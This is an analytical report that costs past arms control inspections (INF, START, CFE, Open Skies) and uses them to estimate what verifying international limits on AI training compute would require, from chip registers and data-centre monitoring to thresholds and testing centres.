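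### Who pays for what

The table is based on the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), which drew on the first two years of INF inspections. It covers INF and the version of START that negotiators expected at the time.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' pay and allowances | Inspecting state |
| Flights to the airport where inspectors enter the country | Inspecting state |
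| Travel inside the country | Inspected state |
| Meals, lodging and escorts | Inspected state |
| Sensors at a factory gate under permanent watch | Inspecting state |
| Fences, roads and inspectors' housing at that gate | Inspected state |
| Destroying weapons and altering bases | The state that owns them |

Other treaties of the period split the costs differently. Under two treaties limiting underground nuclear tests, the inspecting side was to pay for nearly everything except building the lodging. The treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, also covered bases on foreign soil. If inspectors visited an American base in West Germany, the United States would pay for escorts on the base, and West Germany would probably pay for travel there, meals and lodging.

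The two sides still billed each other for some costs. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 14 to the Inspection Protocol* (2002) sets out how to settle the cost of certain goods and services that the inspecting side had to pay for, and the cost of copying missile test data onto tapes. For INF, a 1993 law in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2595* let the Pentagon increase its spending authority by the amount it was owed for helping Soviet or successor-state inspectors, so it could spend the money before being reimbursed.

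### INF inspections

Most of the inspection work under the INF Treaty came early. Over 60 days in the summer of 1988, the Americans had to visit all 133 declared Soviet bases, more than two a day. They returned to watch the Soviet Union destroy its missiles and to confirm that bases had closed. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

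The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors. Its early costs are hard to establish. According to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), government agencies did not always record treaty costs separately, and the figures left out the salaries of full-time military staff. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, says that staying ready to monitor nuclear tests cost the agency about $4 million a year, or 8 percent of its 1995 budget. The whole budget was therefore

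4 / 0.08 = $50 million

By then the agency was working on several treaties, so INF accounted for only part of this.

When INF inspections ended in 2001, the United States had carried out 851 and Russia 540, according to the Acronym Institute. The United States had many more sites to check, and it averaged about six visits per facility, compared with about 17 for Russia.

GAO estimated that the American short-notice inspections from 1991 to 2001 would cost $7.5 million. The quotas for those years allowed 125 visits:

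(5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 125

7,500,000 / 125 = $60,000 per visit

US consumer prices have risen about 2.4-fold since 1991, so this is about $144,000 in 2026 dollars.

Transport often cost more than personnel. For a team of ten visiting a Soviet base, the Congressional Budget Office gives $10,000 to $35,000 for personnel and $12,000 to $80,000 for flights. The Soviet Union sent many of its inspectors on Aeroflot, its commercial airline, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning. The United States used military transport, a practice GAO later criticised under the CFE treaty, where it added about $3 million to the cost.

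Destroying the weapons was a separate expense. The United States spent $128 million destroying 403 Pershing ballistic missiles and 443 cruise missiles. Krass attributes 84 percent of that to the Pershings, or about $267,000 for each Pershing and $46,000 for each cruise missile. The Pershings cost more partly because the army flew their stages home from West Germany before destroying them. Eliminating the missiles also saved their running costs, a saving GAO estimated at $219 million for 1988 alone, almost three times the highest estimate of inspection costs in a normal year.

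### Watching the factory gates

The INF treaty also let each side watch one missile factory around the clock for up to 13 years. The Americans chose Votkinsk, just west of the Urals, and the Soviets chose a plant at Magna, Utah. On 2 July 1988, the first 24 Americans set out for Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors on both sides could patrol the perimeter and check what left the plant, but could not enter it.

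The plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF treaty allowed. The Americans worried that a banned SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25 casing, so they installed an X-ray machine called Cargoscan, which cost about $40 million including its development. The Soviet inspectors at Magna relied on visual inspection alone.

Magna cost the United States $105–110 million to set up, compared with $45–50 million for Votkinsk. The US government reportedly spent about $100 million near Magna to protect its communications from eavesdropping by the Soviet inspectors.

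Each side changed its team about every three weeks. GAO put the American cost of both sites at an average of $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars. Prices have risen about 2.7-fold since then:

12.4 × 2.7 = $33.5 million a year

33.5 million / 365 = about $92,000 a day

A year of permanent monitoring at the two factory gates cost about as much as 200 short-notice inspections. A permanent team could watch every large vehicle that left the factory, which occasional visits could not do. But in the late 1980s neither side had much military reason to cheat, and Krass doubts that the extra confidence was worth the money. START's negotiators considered monitoring four or five sites in each country but settled on one.

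### Why being inspected can cost more

About 30 Soviet inspectors lived at Magna, and the United States needed 50 to 60 people per three-week shift to escort and guard them, but only 30 at Votkinsk. The 1990 estimates for START, in millions of 1990 dollars a year, show the same imbalance.

| Activity | Receiving Soviet inspectors | Inspecting Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | 5 to 50 | 2 to 5 |
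| Visits to suspected sites | 1 to 100 | 1 to 2 |
| Permanent watch at factory gates | 55 to 135 | 25 to 75 |
| Total | 61 to 285 | 28 to 82 |

Receiving inspectors was therefore expected to cost between two and three and a half times as much as sending them.

The host country has to prepare even sites that inspectors never visit. Under INF, inspectors named the base they wanted to see about nine hours ahead, so every base had to be ready. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that altering a base and practising for inspections would cost $250,000 to $1 million. For the 30 American bases that START might cover, preparation could cost up to $30 million before any inspections took place.

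The host also has to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. American officials assumed that most foreign inspectors were trained intelligence officers. Plans and coverings to hide sensitive equipment could cost up to $250,000 per site. If a private factory had to stop work during a visit, the government might have to compensate the owner. Estimates of the cost of this disruption range from $100,000 to $5 million, and the upper figure is as much as 83 short-notice INF inspections would cost.

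Hosting inspections costs less when a site has fewer secrets to protect. CFE inspections cost the United States little, because inspectors visited only its bases in Europe and a tank depot holds fewer secrets than a missile factory. AI data centres hold valuable commercial secrets, so the cost of hosting inspections there would probably be closer to that of a missile factory, and a US-China agreement would have to allow for this.

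The budgets of international inspectorates leave out most of these costs. Before chemical weapons inspections began, the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an inspection at a commercial plant could cost from $10,000 to $500,000. The OPCW's average of about €105,000 per industry visit covers only its own spending, not the plant's.

The host pays these costs, so the inspecting side has little financial reason to limit its requests. Quotas limit the host's spending and protect its secrets.

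### The 1990 estimates and the outcomes

Krass compared the Congressional Budget Office's estimates with later figures and concluded that inspections had consistently cost less than predicted. The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| INF cost to the United States | Estimate in 1990 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits to Soviet bases, 1991–2001 | 10 to 20 | 7.5 |
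| Both factory gates, per year | 30 to 50 | 12.4 |
| All monitoring over 13 years | 641 to 1,216 | 490 |
| Destroying American missiles | 55 to 135 | 128 |

Only the last figure is final. The others come from 1991 and 1992 studies that combined early experience with forecasts for the remaining years. The estimate for destroying missiles was fairly accurate, with the outcome near the top of the range, so the evidence of overestimation concerns inspections, especially those at factory gates.

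The CFE treaty supports Krass's conclusion less clearly than it first appears to. It cost the United States about $135 million in its first three years, the last of them a projection. If all the one-time costs fell in that period, the lowest estimate was

105 + (3 × 25) = $180 million

But that estimate included observation flights, which Open Skies later covered under a separate treaty. Without the lowest amounts for flights ($40 million at the start and $10 million a year), the estimate becomes

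65 + (3 × 15) = $110 million

so the actual cost was slightly above the low end.

The 1990 study estimated that START would have one-time costs of $410 million to $1,830 million, including $260 million to $1,090 million for destroying American weapons, and yearly costs of $100 million to $390 million. Two studies in 1992 gave lower estimates. For comparison, the 1990 study's one-time costs come to about $27 million to $122 million a year when spread evenly over the treaty's 15 years.

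| Study | Average yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, 1990 | 127 to 512 |
| Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1992 | 100 to 200 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 1992 (verification only) | 51 |

The negotiators' decision to monitor one factory instead of four or five explains much of the difference. Factory monitoring made up $80 million to $210 million of the yearly costs in the 1990 study. If one pair of sites cost about $13 million a year, as INF experience suggests, the estimate of START's yearly cost falls to between $32 million and $195 million. Krass expected $50 million to $100 million.

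All these START figures are forecasts, because inspections began only in March 1995, too late for Krass to compare them with actual spending. He had good reason to expect that they were also too high, but the INF and CFE figures don't prove it.

New START dropped permanent factory monitoring and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If each cost the same as a short-notice INF visit, a full year's quota would cost

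18 × 144,000 = $2.6 million

in 2026 dollars, excluding military pay and the cost of receiving the other side. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Without inspections, governments have to rely more on satellites and other intelligence. The Congressional Budget Office (2020) listed expanding American intelligence capabilities as a possible response to the treaty's expiry. In 1990 a large imaging satellite may have cost about $1.5 billion, or $3.8 billion in 2026 dollars. Satellites do much more than verify treaties, but at that price a government saves little by losing its inspections.

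### Flights and aircraft under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty sets how many flights each member may conduct over others and how many it must accept. For the United States, both quotas were 31 at first and later rose to 42. The Pentagon planned to conduct only about half the flights it was allowed, 15 a year at first and 22 later.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observing state pays most of the cost of a flight. It can bring its own aircraft, but the host may insist on supplying one, which was expected to cost the United States about the same. The host pays for ground support, security and escorts, which Krass puts at about $25,000 per flight in the United States. Any member can buy the images from any flight, so countries without their own aircraft still have access to them.

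Operating the aircraft for one American flight would cost $100,000 to $150,000 in the prices of the mid-1990s. With 22 flights in each direction, the yearly cost would be

(22 × 125,000) + (22 × 25,000) = $3.3 million

The On-Site Inspection Agency expected to need $8.5 million for Open Skies in 2001, including management, data processing and maintenance. That is about $193,000 per flight for 44 flights.

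The aircraft themselves added a large fixed cost. In 1992 and 1993 Congress provided $93.7 million, mostly to convert three military aircraft into OC-135Bs carrying treaty cameras. The treaty took effect in 2002, and the United States left in 2020. If it flew 22 missions a year for 18 of those years, the conversion cost

93.7 million / (22 × 18) = $237,000 per flight

which is more than the cost of operating the plane. With fewer flights, the cost per flight would be higher.

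By 2019 the United States had two OC-135Bs in use, and the Air Force wanted to replace them with business jets carrying digital cameras. In *Arms Control Implementation* (2019), the Air Force planned to spend $189.7 million on development from 2019 to 2022. It had also received $125 million for the project, according to Military Times' *The Air Force cancels its Open Skies recapitalization program*. If these sums don't overlap, the new aircraft would have cost at least $315 million, or about $715,000 per flight if they made 22 flights a year for 20 years.

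### The part cost played in the American withdrawal

The old aircraft gave the treaty's critics a financial argument. In October 2019 Senator Tom Cotton urged the president to withdraw and spend the "hundreds of millions of dollars" on combat power, in a post quoted by Forecast International's *U.S. Reportedly Preparing to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty, Impacting OC-135 Replacement* (2019). The flights cost a few million dollars a year, so his figure makes sense only if it includes aircraft. Critics also said satellites could replace the flights. Supporters replied that the treaty gave the United States easier access to information about Russian troop movements.

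Congress voted $41.5 million for 2020 to replace the Open Skies planes. The Air Force had planned to request another $76 million for 2021 but left it out of the final request, the Arms Control Association reports. In March 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told senators that he would not replace the planes until the government had decided on the treaty's future, according to Air Force Times' *DoD won't offer contract for new Open Skies plane* (2020).

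The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and the Air Force cancelled the replacement of its treaty planes on 14 July. Senator Tom Cotton said he was "particularly heartened" that the country would not have to pay for new planes, according to the Arms Control Association.

Cost probably strengthened the case for leaving the treaty but did not cause the decision. The administration's main stated reason was that Russia was violating the treaty, and Congress had been willing to pay for replacing the aircraft. But after Esper stopped the replacement, staying in the treaty meant either restarting an expensive purchase or continuing to fly aircraft that were increasingly hard to maintain.

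Disposing of the planes then made it harder for the United States to return to the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020) quotes an official who called them "cost-prohibitive" to maintain and said the government had begun to get rid of them. The Air Force later decided to scrap both aircraft and dispose of their cameras. The Association's *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* says the $41.5 million was spent on new digital cameras, but the Association's earlier reports describe the money as part of the effort to replace the aircraft.

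### Cost per inspection in 2026 dollars

The table adjusts older amounts for inflation using the US consumer price index. It multiplies amounts from 1991 and 1992 by 2.4 and those from the mid-1990s by 2.2.

| Treaty and what the figure covers | Cost at the time | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| INF: one short-notice visit to a Soviet base | $60,000 | $144,000 |
| INF: all American monitoring costs, divided by 1,391 inspections | $352,000 | $845,000 |
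| START: all American verification costs, divided by planned inspections | $360,000 to $560,000 | $0.9 million to $1.4 million |
| New START: one visit at the INF price | – | $144,000 |
| Open Skies: operating the aircraft for one American flight | $100,000 to $150,000 | $220,000 to $330,000 |
| Open Skies: yearly programme, divided by all planned flights | $193,000 | $425,000 |

The higher INF figure is much larger than the lower one because it also includes research, management, monitoring at factory gates and the cost of receiving Soviet inspectors. The lower figure is useful for estimating the cost of one more visit, and the higher one for planning a whole system.

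Including military pay could raise the lower figure, GAO's $60,000, considerably. The Congressional Budget Office allowed up to $35,000 in personnel costs for a week-long visit by ten people. Adding the full $35,000 gives $95,000, or about $228,000 in 2026 dollars. This may count some allowances twice, so the true figure probably lies between $144,000, which is GAO's figure in 2026 dollars, and $228,000.

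The number of INF inspections is also uncertain. First visits, closing visits, short-notice visits and visits to watch missiles being destroyed should add up to about 570 American inspections, far fewer than the 851 reported. The higher count may include changes of team at Votkinsk. If so, an ordinary inspection cost more on average than the table shows.

The START figure combines a 1992 cost forecast with the 1990 study's estimate of 90 to 140 inspections a year in both countries. The second Open Skies figure is also based on planned flights. Neither Open Skies figure includes the cost of buying or converting aircraft.

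These figures exclude satellites and most research. According to Krass, four American agencies spent about $220 million on verification research in 1994, not counting secret intelligence work. That is more than four times the On-Site Inspection Agency's 1995 budget.

### Does paying for yourself prevent arrears?

Self-funding avoids most of the unpaid contributions that have troubled the IAEA and the OPCW. If one government spends less on its own inspectors, the other side's inspectors are still funded. Russia kept inspecting under INF through the collapse of the Soviet economy in the 1990s, which suggests that a country in economic trouble can continue inspections.

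But a government can underfund its own inspections just as it can withhold dues. The treaties require a country to let inspectors in, but not to use its own quota. The Pentagon could plan to use only half of its Open Skies flights without owing anyone money or appearing on a list of debtors. The Senate Intelligence Committee also noted that the staff who analysed the images would be paid from existing budgets, so the work had to compete with other military priorities.

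Money can also arrive late. GAO found that inspectors, escorts and linguists had to be in place four to six months before a treaty took effect, but Congress may not want to pay for a treaty it has not approved. If it doesn't, agencies have to take money from other programmes. In 1995 the inspector general of the US arms control agency warned that the country could not fund all the agreements it was considering.

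A rich country can also spend too much, because no committee of other members has to approve its budget. The United States insisted on measuring large Soviet nuclear tests with a cable buried near the bomb. Supporters of this method said it would reduce the measurement error from about 50 percent to 30 percent. The 1990 study put the cost of monitoring two to six tests a year at $50 million to $100 million, or very roughly $20 million per test, but both countries then stopped testing. Krass calls the method "verification overkill", since the extra precision would not have made cheating much harder.

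Poorer treaty parties have fewer choices. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the INF inspections in the United States among themselves. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one INF site each, took no part in inspections once those sites were gone, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *START and INF treaty inspections* (2012). They may have lacked money, but they also had little at stake.

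Under Open Skies, several countries can share a flight. Sharing flights helped American allies that had no suitable aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*. It also made them dependent on a partner, and they lost the use of American planes when the United States left.

Destroying weapons was a heavier burden than inspecting them. The Soviet Union had paid to destroy its INF missiles without foreign help, but its successors needed aid to carry out START. Through the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States contributed an average of about $140 million a year in the first three years to help them destroy their strategic weapons. That was more than Krass expected the United States to spend each year on its own START obligations. Each side still formally paid for its own obligations, and the former Soviet states could count on this help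 only as long as Congress kept voting for it.

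## What verifying limits on AI compute would require, and the published cost figures

Inspectors at a Soviet base could count missiles, but inspectors checking a limit on AI compute would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Nobody appears to have published a full costing of this work. Three of the partial figures rest on worked estimates of the cost of an American testing centre, of administering American chip rules and of delays in opening data centres. The others are expectations, illustrations or grant totals.

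### What a limit would say

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP. A treaty could cap the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. It would also need a threshold below which inspectors don't check, because nobody can watch every computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to verify everything above it. The treaty would also have to specify which chips count. The paper covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

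Governments might also want rules on how developers use large amounts of compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that new models must pass certain risk tests before wide release. They argue that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule says, because inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code a data centre used. In practice, inspectors would have three questions to answer:

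- Where are the chips, and who owns them?
- What are declared data centres doing with them? The operator's account has to be true and complete, and the work it describes has to be allowed.
- Do undeclared data centres exist?

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centres is a poor use of money if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

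### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors could immediately start the visits described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), in which they would count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Baker and colleagues propose keeping costs down by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, but they expect chips already in use to be harder to trace.

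The closest thing to a researched price for a chip register is the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill would make exporters add security mechanisms to the supply chain for advanced AI chips, possibly including location trackers or on-site audits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees:

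10 × 240,000 = $2.4 million a year

The total is $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which covers writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the trackers and audits, because federal budget rules don't count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate on business. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of locating chips, though it does indicate the administrative cost of a register.

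*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares three ways to check a chip's location but gives no prices. The cheapest is to send the chip a signal from servers at known locations and time its response, which limits how far away it can be. This gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A video tour of the site takes more work, and an operator could fake it with AI-generated footage. On-site inspections are the most reliable but most expensive method. Avellar suggests combining the three, so that an odd signal leads to a video call or a visit.

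The US administration requested $450 million for BIS, which enforces export controls, in the 2027 financial year. Avellar expects that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. The money would cover export controls on all kinds of goods, so only part of it would go towards controls on AI chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Cameras help with both problems. The IAEA's replacement cameras cost about €30,000 each, although an AI data centre is an easier place for a camera than a pool of used nuclear fuel. Most data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would need ones that reveal tampering.

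Speed would add to the cost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, authorities should have found and begun monitoring every cluster larger than 1,000 H100s by the tenth day. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing AI hardware. International inspectors would accompany all major chip transfers and continually monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

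National authorities would do much of this early work, but the inspectorate would still need trained people within days. Money alone would not be enough, as the IAEA's shortage of inspectors for the Iran deal showed. An AI inspectorate on MIRI's timetable would probably have to borrow most of its first staff from governments, as UNSCOM did in Iraq.

### Checking what declared data centres do

Inspectors can check how a data centre uses its chips by accounting for the time they run. The operator declares all its large computing jobs, and inspectors rerun random parts of them to check that the declarations are true. They then compare the computing time those jobs needed with the time the chips were running. The data centre passes if the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a banned training run.

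Verifying limits on AI compute requires measurements that the operator can't falsify. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. To keep the margin of error small, inspectors might need one device per chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but would make hiding computing easier. Neither option has a published price.

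*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs fewer devices because it monitors only the connections between the data centre and the outside world. The device gives inspectors a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match the operator's records if the operator later altered them. Inspectors can ask for a sample of the data, but only a secure computer reads it.

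Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with cheaper parts. The think tank IFP puts the full cost of a US government AI specialist at about $350,000 a year. If the team has five people and takes six months, the labour costs

5 × 0.5 × 350,000 = $875,000

and the whole device less than $1.75 million. This is only an illustration of an expectation. Nobody has built the device, and a software simulation of it handled 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. Faster hardware exists, but a large site would need many such devices, and they would also have to withstand attacks by a government.

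The rerunning may be cheaper than it sounds, because the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ = 96 percent

If one record in a hundred is false, about 320 samples give the same confidence. But sampling can't find work the operator never recorded, so it doesn't replace the bookkeeping.

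The samples contain trade secrets, so both sides would have to trust the place where inspectors rerun them. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre where the inspectors supply and secure the machines, while the inspected side controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a scheme whose two main parts are a similar centre and monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. They believe that with serious effort governments could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years, and they classify such rules as verifiable after five years of work. These timelines are expert judgements, and a delay in any of the hardware would delay the whole scheme.

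The trusted centre also needs suitable chips. Inspectors who distrust the other side's chips could simulate them on their own hardware, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said this would take on the order of 10,000 times as much computing. Simulation would be practical only for tiny samples. Inspectors could instead have the operator adapt its code to the inspectors' chips, or run the operator's type of chip under tight controls.

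Verification is harder when AI models give slightly different outputs each time a computation is repeated, because an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a centre with 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable computation would largely prevent such leaks, but operators would have to run their systems that way and keep detailed logs.

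The first real prices may come from pilot projects. The company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a system that records traffic and reruns computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing similar methods on racks with H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat those methods. Amodo's post gives no costs, and any prices from these pilots will cover only a few racks with a willing operator.

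### Research, retrofits and replacement

Chips could also monitor themselves. Some already have features that let them run only approved software or sign a record of what they computed. This would give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security chip in 2020, despite its high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production, so the owners would have to replace the chips.

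Baker and colleagues illustrate what this could cost with 4 million H100s at $30,000 each:

4,000,000 × 30,000 = $120 billion

This is roughly 250 times the IAEA's annual regular budget, but it isn't a forecast. The 4 million comes from one estimate of Nvidia's data-centre chip shipments in 2023, which included cheaper models, and shipments have grown since. Owners also replace old chips routinely. If a treaty let them wait until then, the only extra cost would be for better security in the new chips, but the change would take several years longer.

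Retrofitting existing chips would be much cheaper than replacing them. One proposed device would connect a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, not counting the time to make and install millions of devices.

Research funding is tiny compared with the cost of replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for this type of device in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 programme for related hardware. Together these come to between $6.1 million and $14.1 million, whereas American agencies spent $220 million on arms control verification research in 1994. The AI total leaves out other sources, such as government support for Lucid's tests, but the gap is still very large. If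 a few hundred million dollars of research made it possible to keep most existing chips, it would save many times what it cost.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Much of the search for hidden sites would use tools that governments already have. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, records of power use, customs data, financial monitoring and whistleblowers. The large powers have already paid for expensive satellites, so the added cost would mainly be analysts' time. A smaller country would have to buy commercial images or rely on someone else's intelligence.

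Each tool has a weakness. A government could put a data centre underground, build it at a power station to disguise its electricity use, or fill it with older or locally made chips that never crossed a border. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves. A complete chip register limits how many chips a government could hide, while a search for buildings has no obvious end. MIRI's draft treaty would have investigators look at every site with especially high or unusual power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

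Employees may be the cheapest source of information. The published lists of contributors to three well-known AI models contain 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An hour with each of the Gemini contributors would take one interviewer

1,254 / 8 = 157 working days

and a team of ten just over three weeks. The weakness of interviews is that a secret project could use a small group of loyal staff, and AI systems may do more of their work in future.

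Whistleblowers might want a reward for the risk they take. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. An inspectorate without the power to fine anyone would have to pay rewards from its own budget, so it could not promise sums of that size.

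### What operators would pay

As at the missile sites, hosting inspections could cost more than carrying them out. The best available figure for downtime comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models the effect of opening a data centre late. A delay of one year costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. Spread over the year, that is

500,000,000 / 365 = $1.4 million a day

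This is about ten times the cost of a short-notice INF visit in 2026 dollars. The true figure could well be higher, because an operator that shuts down during normal operation, unlike one that opens late, still has to pay staff and may break contracts with customers. An inspector who counts chips while they are running causes almost none of this loss. Inspection rules should therefore allow a full shutdown only when there is a specific suspicion.

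Slower computing could cost more than the visits. By the same rough measure, a device that reduced output by 1 percent would cost the site $5 million a year, twice what BIS would spend administering the chip security bill. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one way of removing hidden messages from a model's output would slow it by less than 0.02 percent, which would cost this site about $100,000 a year at most. They also expect storing records for later checks to be a negligible part of a data centre's running costs.

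Other measures restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128 and limiting each group's connection to the outside. The groups could still answer text questions efficiently but could not easily join a large training run. An operator that only runs models for customers would lose little, but one that also trains models would lose much of the value of its hardware, because the limit would hinder even training that the treaty allows.

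Operators would also have to protect their secrets from the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators scan each device, take apart a random sample and oversee the manufacturing. Nobody has estimated what this would cost. It would probably be expensive at first and cheaper later, because the two sides could agree on one simple design and use it everywhere.

### How the threshold changes the cost

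MIRI has proposed that no unmonitored site should have more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. One objection is that this is far too low. The largest training runs in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that, so 16 of them would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds

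or about 1,980 years. They would also have too little memory for such a model. Even if better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, 64 chips would take about 50 years, so the objector would allow sites of that size.

But MIRI's proposal would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the largest runs. Developers can also train with less precise numbers, which doubles the speed of an H100. On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach the cap in

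10²⁴ / (0.5 × 16 × 2 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years, and 64 chips in six months. A limit of 16 is therefore reasonable if the cap is. The real disagreement is over how much training the treaty should allow.

The table uses the faster speed for other thresholds. The last column shows the largest number of sites inspectors might have to monitor if the world had 4 million H100s and every site only just met the threshold.

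| Chips per site | Price of the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Most sites to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $480,000 | 2 years | 990 years | 250,000 |
| 64 | $1.9 million | 6 months | 250 years | 62,500 |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 12 days | 16 years | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | $150 million | 2 days | 3 years | 800 |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 3 hours | 2 months | 40 |

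If governments only wanted to prevent training runs larger than those of 2025, they could leave sites of 1,000 chips unmonitored and inspect at most 4,000 larger ones, about three times as many as the IAEA covers. Under MIRI's cap, a 1,000-chip site could break the treaty in less than two weeks. Under either limit, the actual number of sites would be much lower than the maximum, because most AI chips are in large data centres. However, the number of small sites is the hardest to estimate.

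Experts disagree widely about how large a computing cluster should be before it is monitored. Baker and colleagues focus on clusters with thousands of chips but say a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be more practical, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could link several sites of about 5,000 chips for one banned training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues likewise assume that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one.

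MIRI would have governments move their chips into fewer, larger data centres. If all 4 million chips were in groups of 100,000, inspectors would have only 40 sites to watch. This would save the inspectorate money, but someone would have to pay for the move, new buildings and power supplies.

The cost of monitoring would also rise over time. Better training methods let developers achieve the same result with less compute, so they can gradually build more capable models under a fixed threshold. If governments lower the threshold, more sites come under inspection. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could prevent a given level of AI capability indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time. An inspectorate might therefore need its largest budget in its later years, unlike the chemical weapons inspectors, who had less to do as countries destroyed their stockpiles.

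### What a technical testing centre costs

If a treaty required models to pass safety tests, the inspectorate would also need people who can run those tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its tasks and at least $84 million for all of them. CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, and the administration requested $27 million for 2027.

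IFP based its estimate on the tasks the government had given CAISI, interviews with members of leading testing organisations and staffing at similar institutes. It argues for a larger CAISI, so its view of what the centre needs isn't neutral, but it publishes its method.

| Work in the full version | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
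| Following AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Management, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | about 32 |

The method also gives a rough number of staff. IFP adds 10 percent to personnel costs for overhead, then another 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing. The total is therefore about 1.3 times the personnel cost:

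1.10 × 1.18 = 1.298

26 / 1.298 = $20.0 million for staff

20.0 / 0.35 = 57 people

The same calculation gives about 185 people for the full version. Computing accounts for only $1.8 million in the limited version and $5.7 million in the full one, so a testing centre, like an inspectorate, spends most of its money on people. The salary in IFP's estimate is $195,200, while the IAEA spends roughly €127,000 per employee including benefits. An international body that paid the IAEA's rates could struggle to hire the same specialists.

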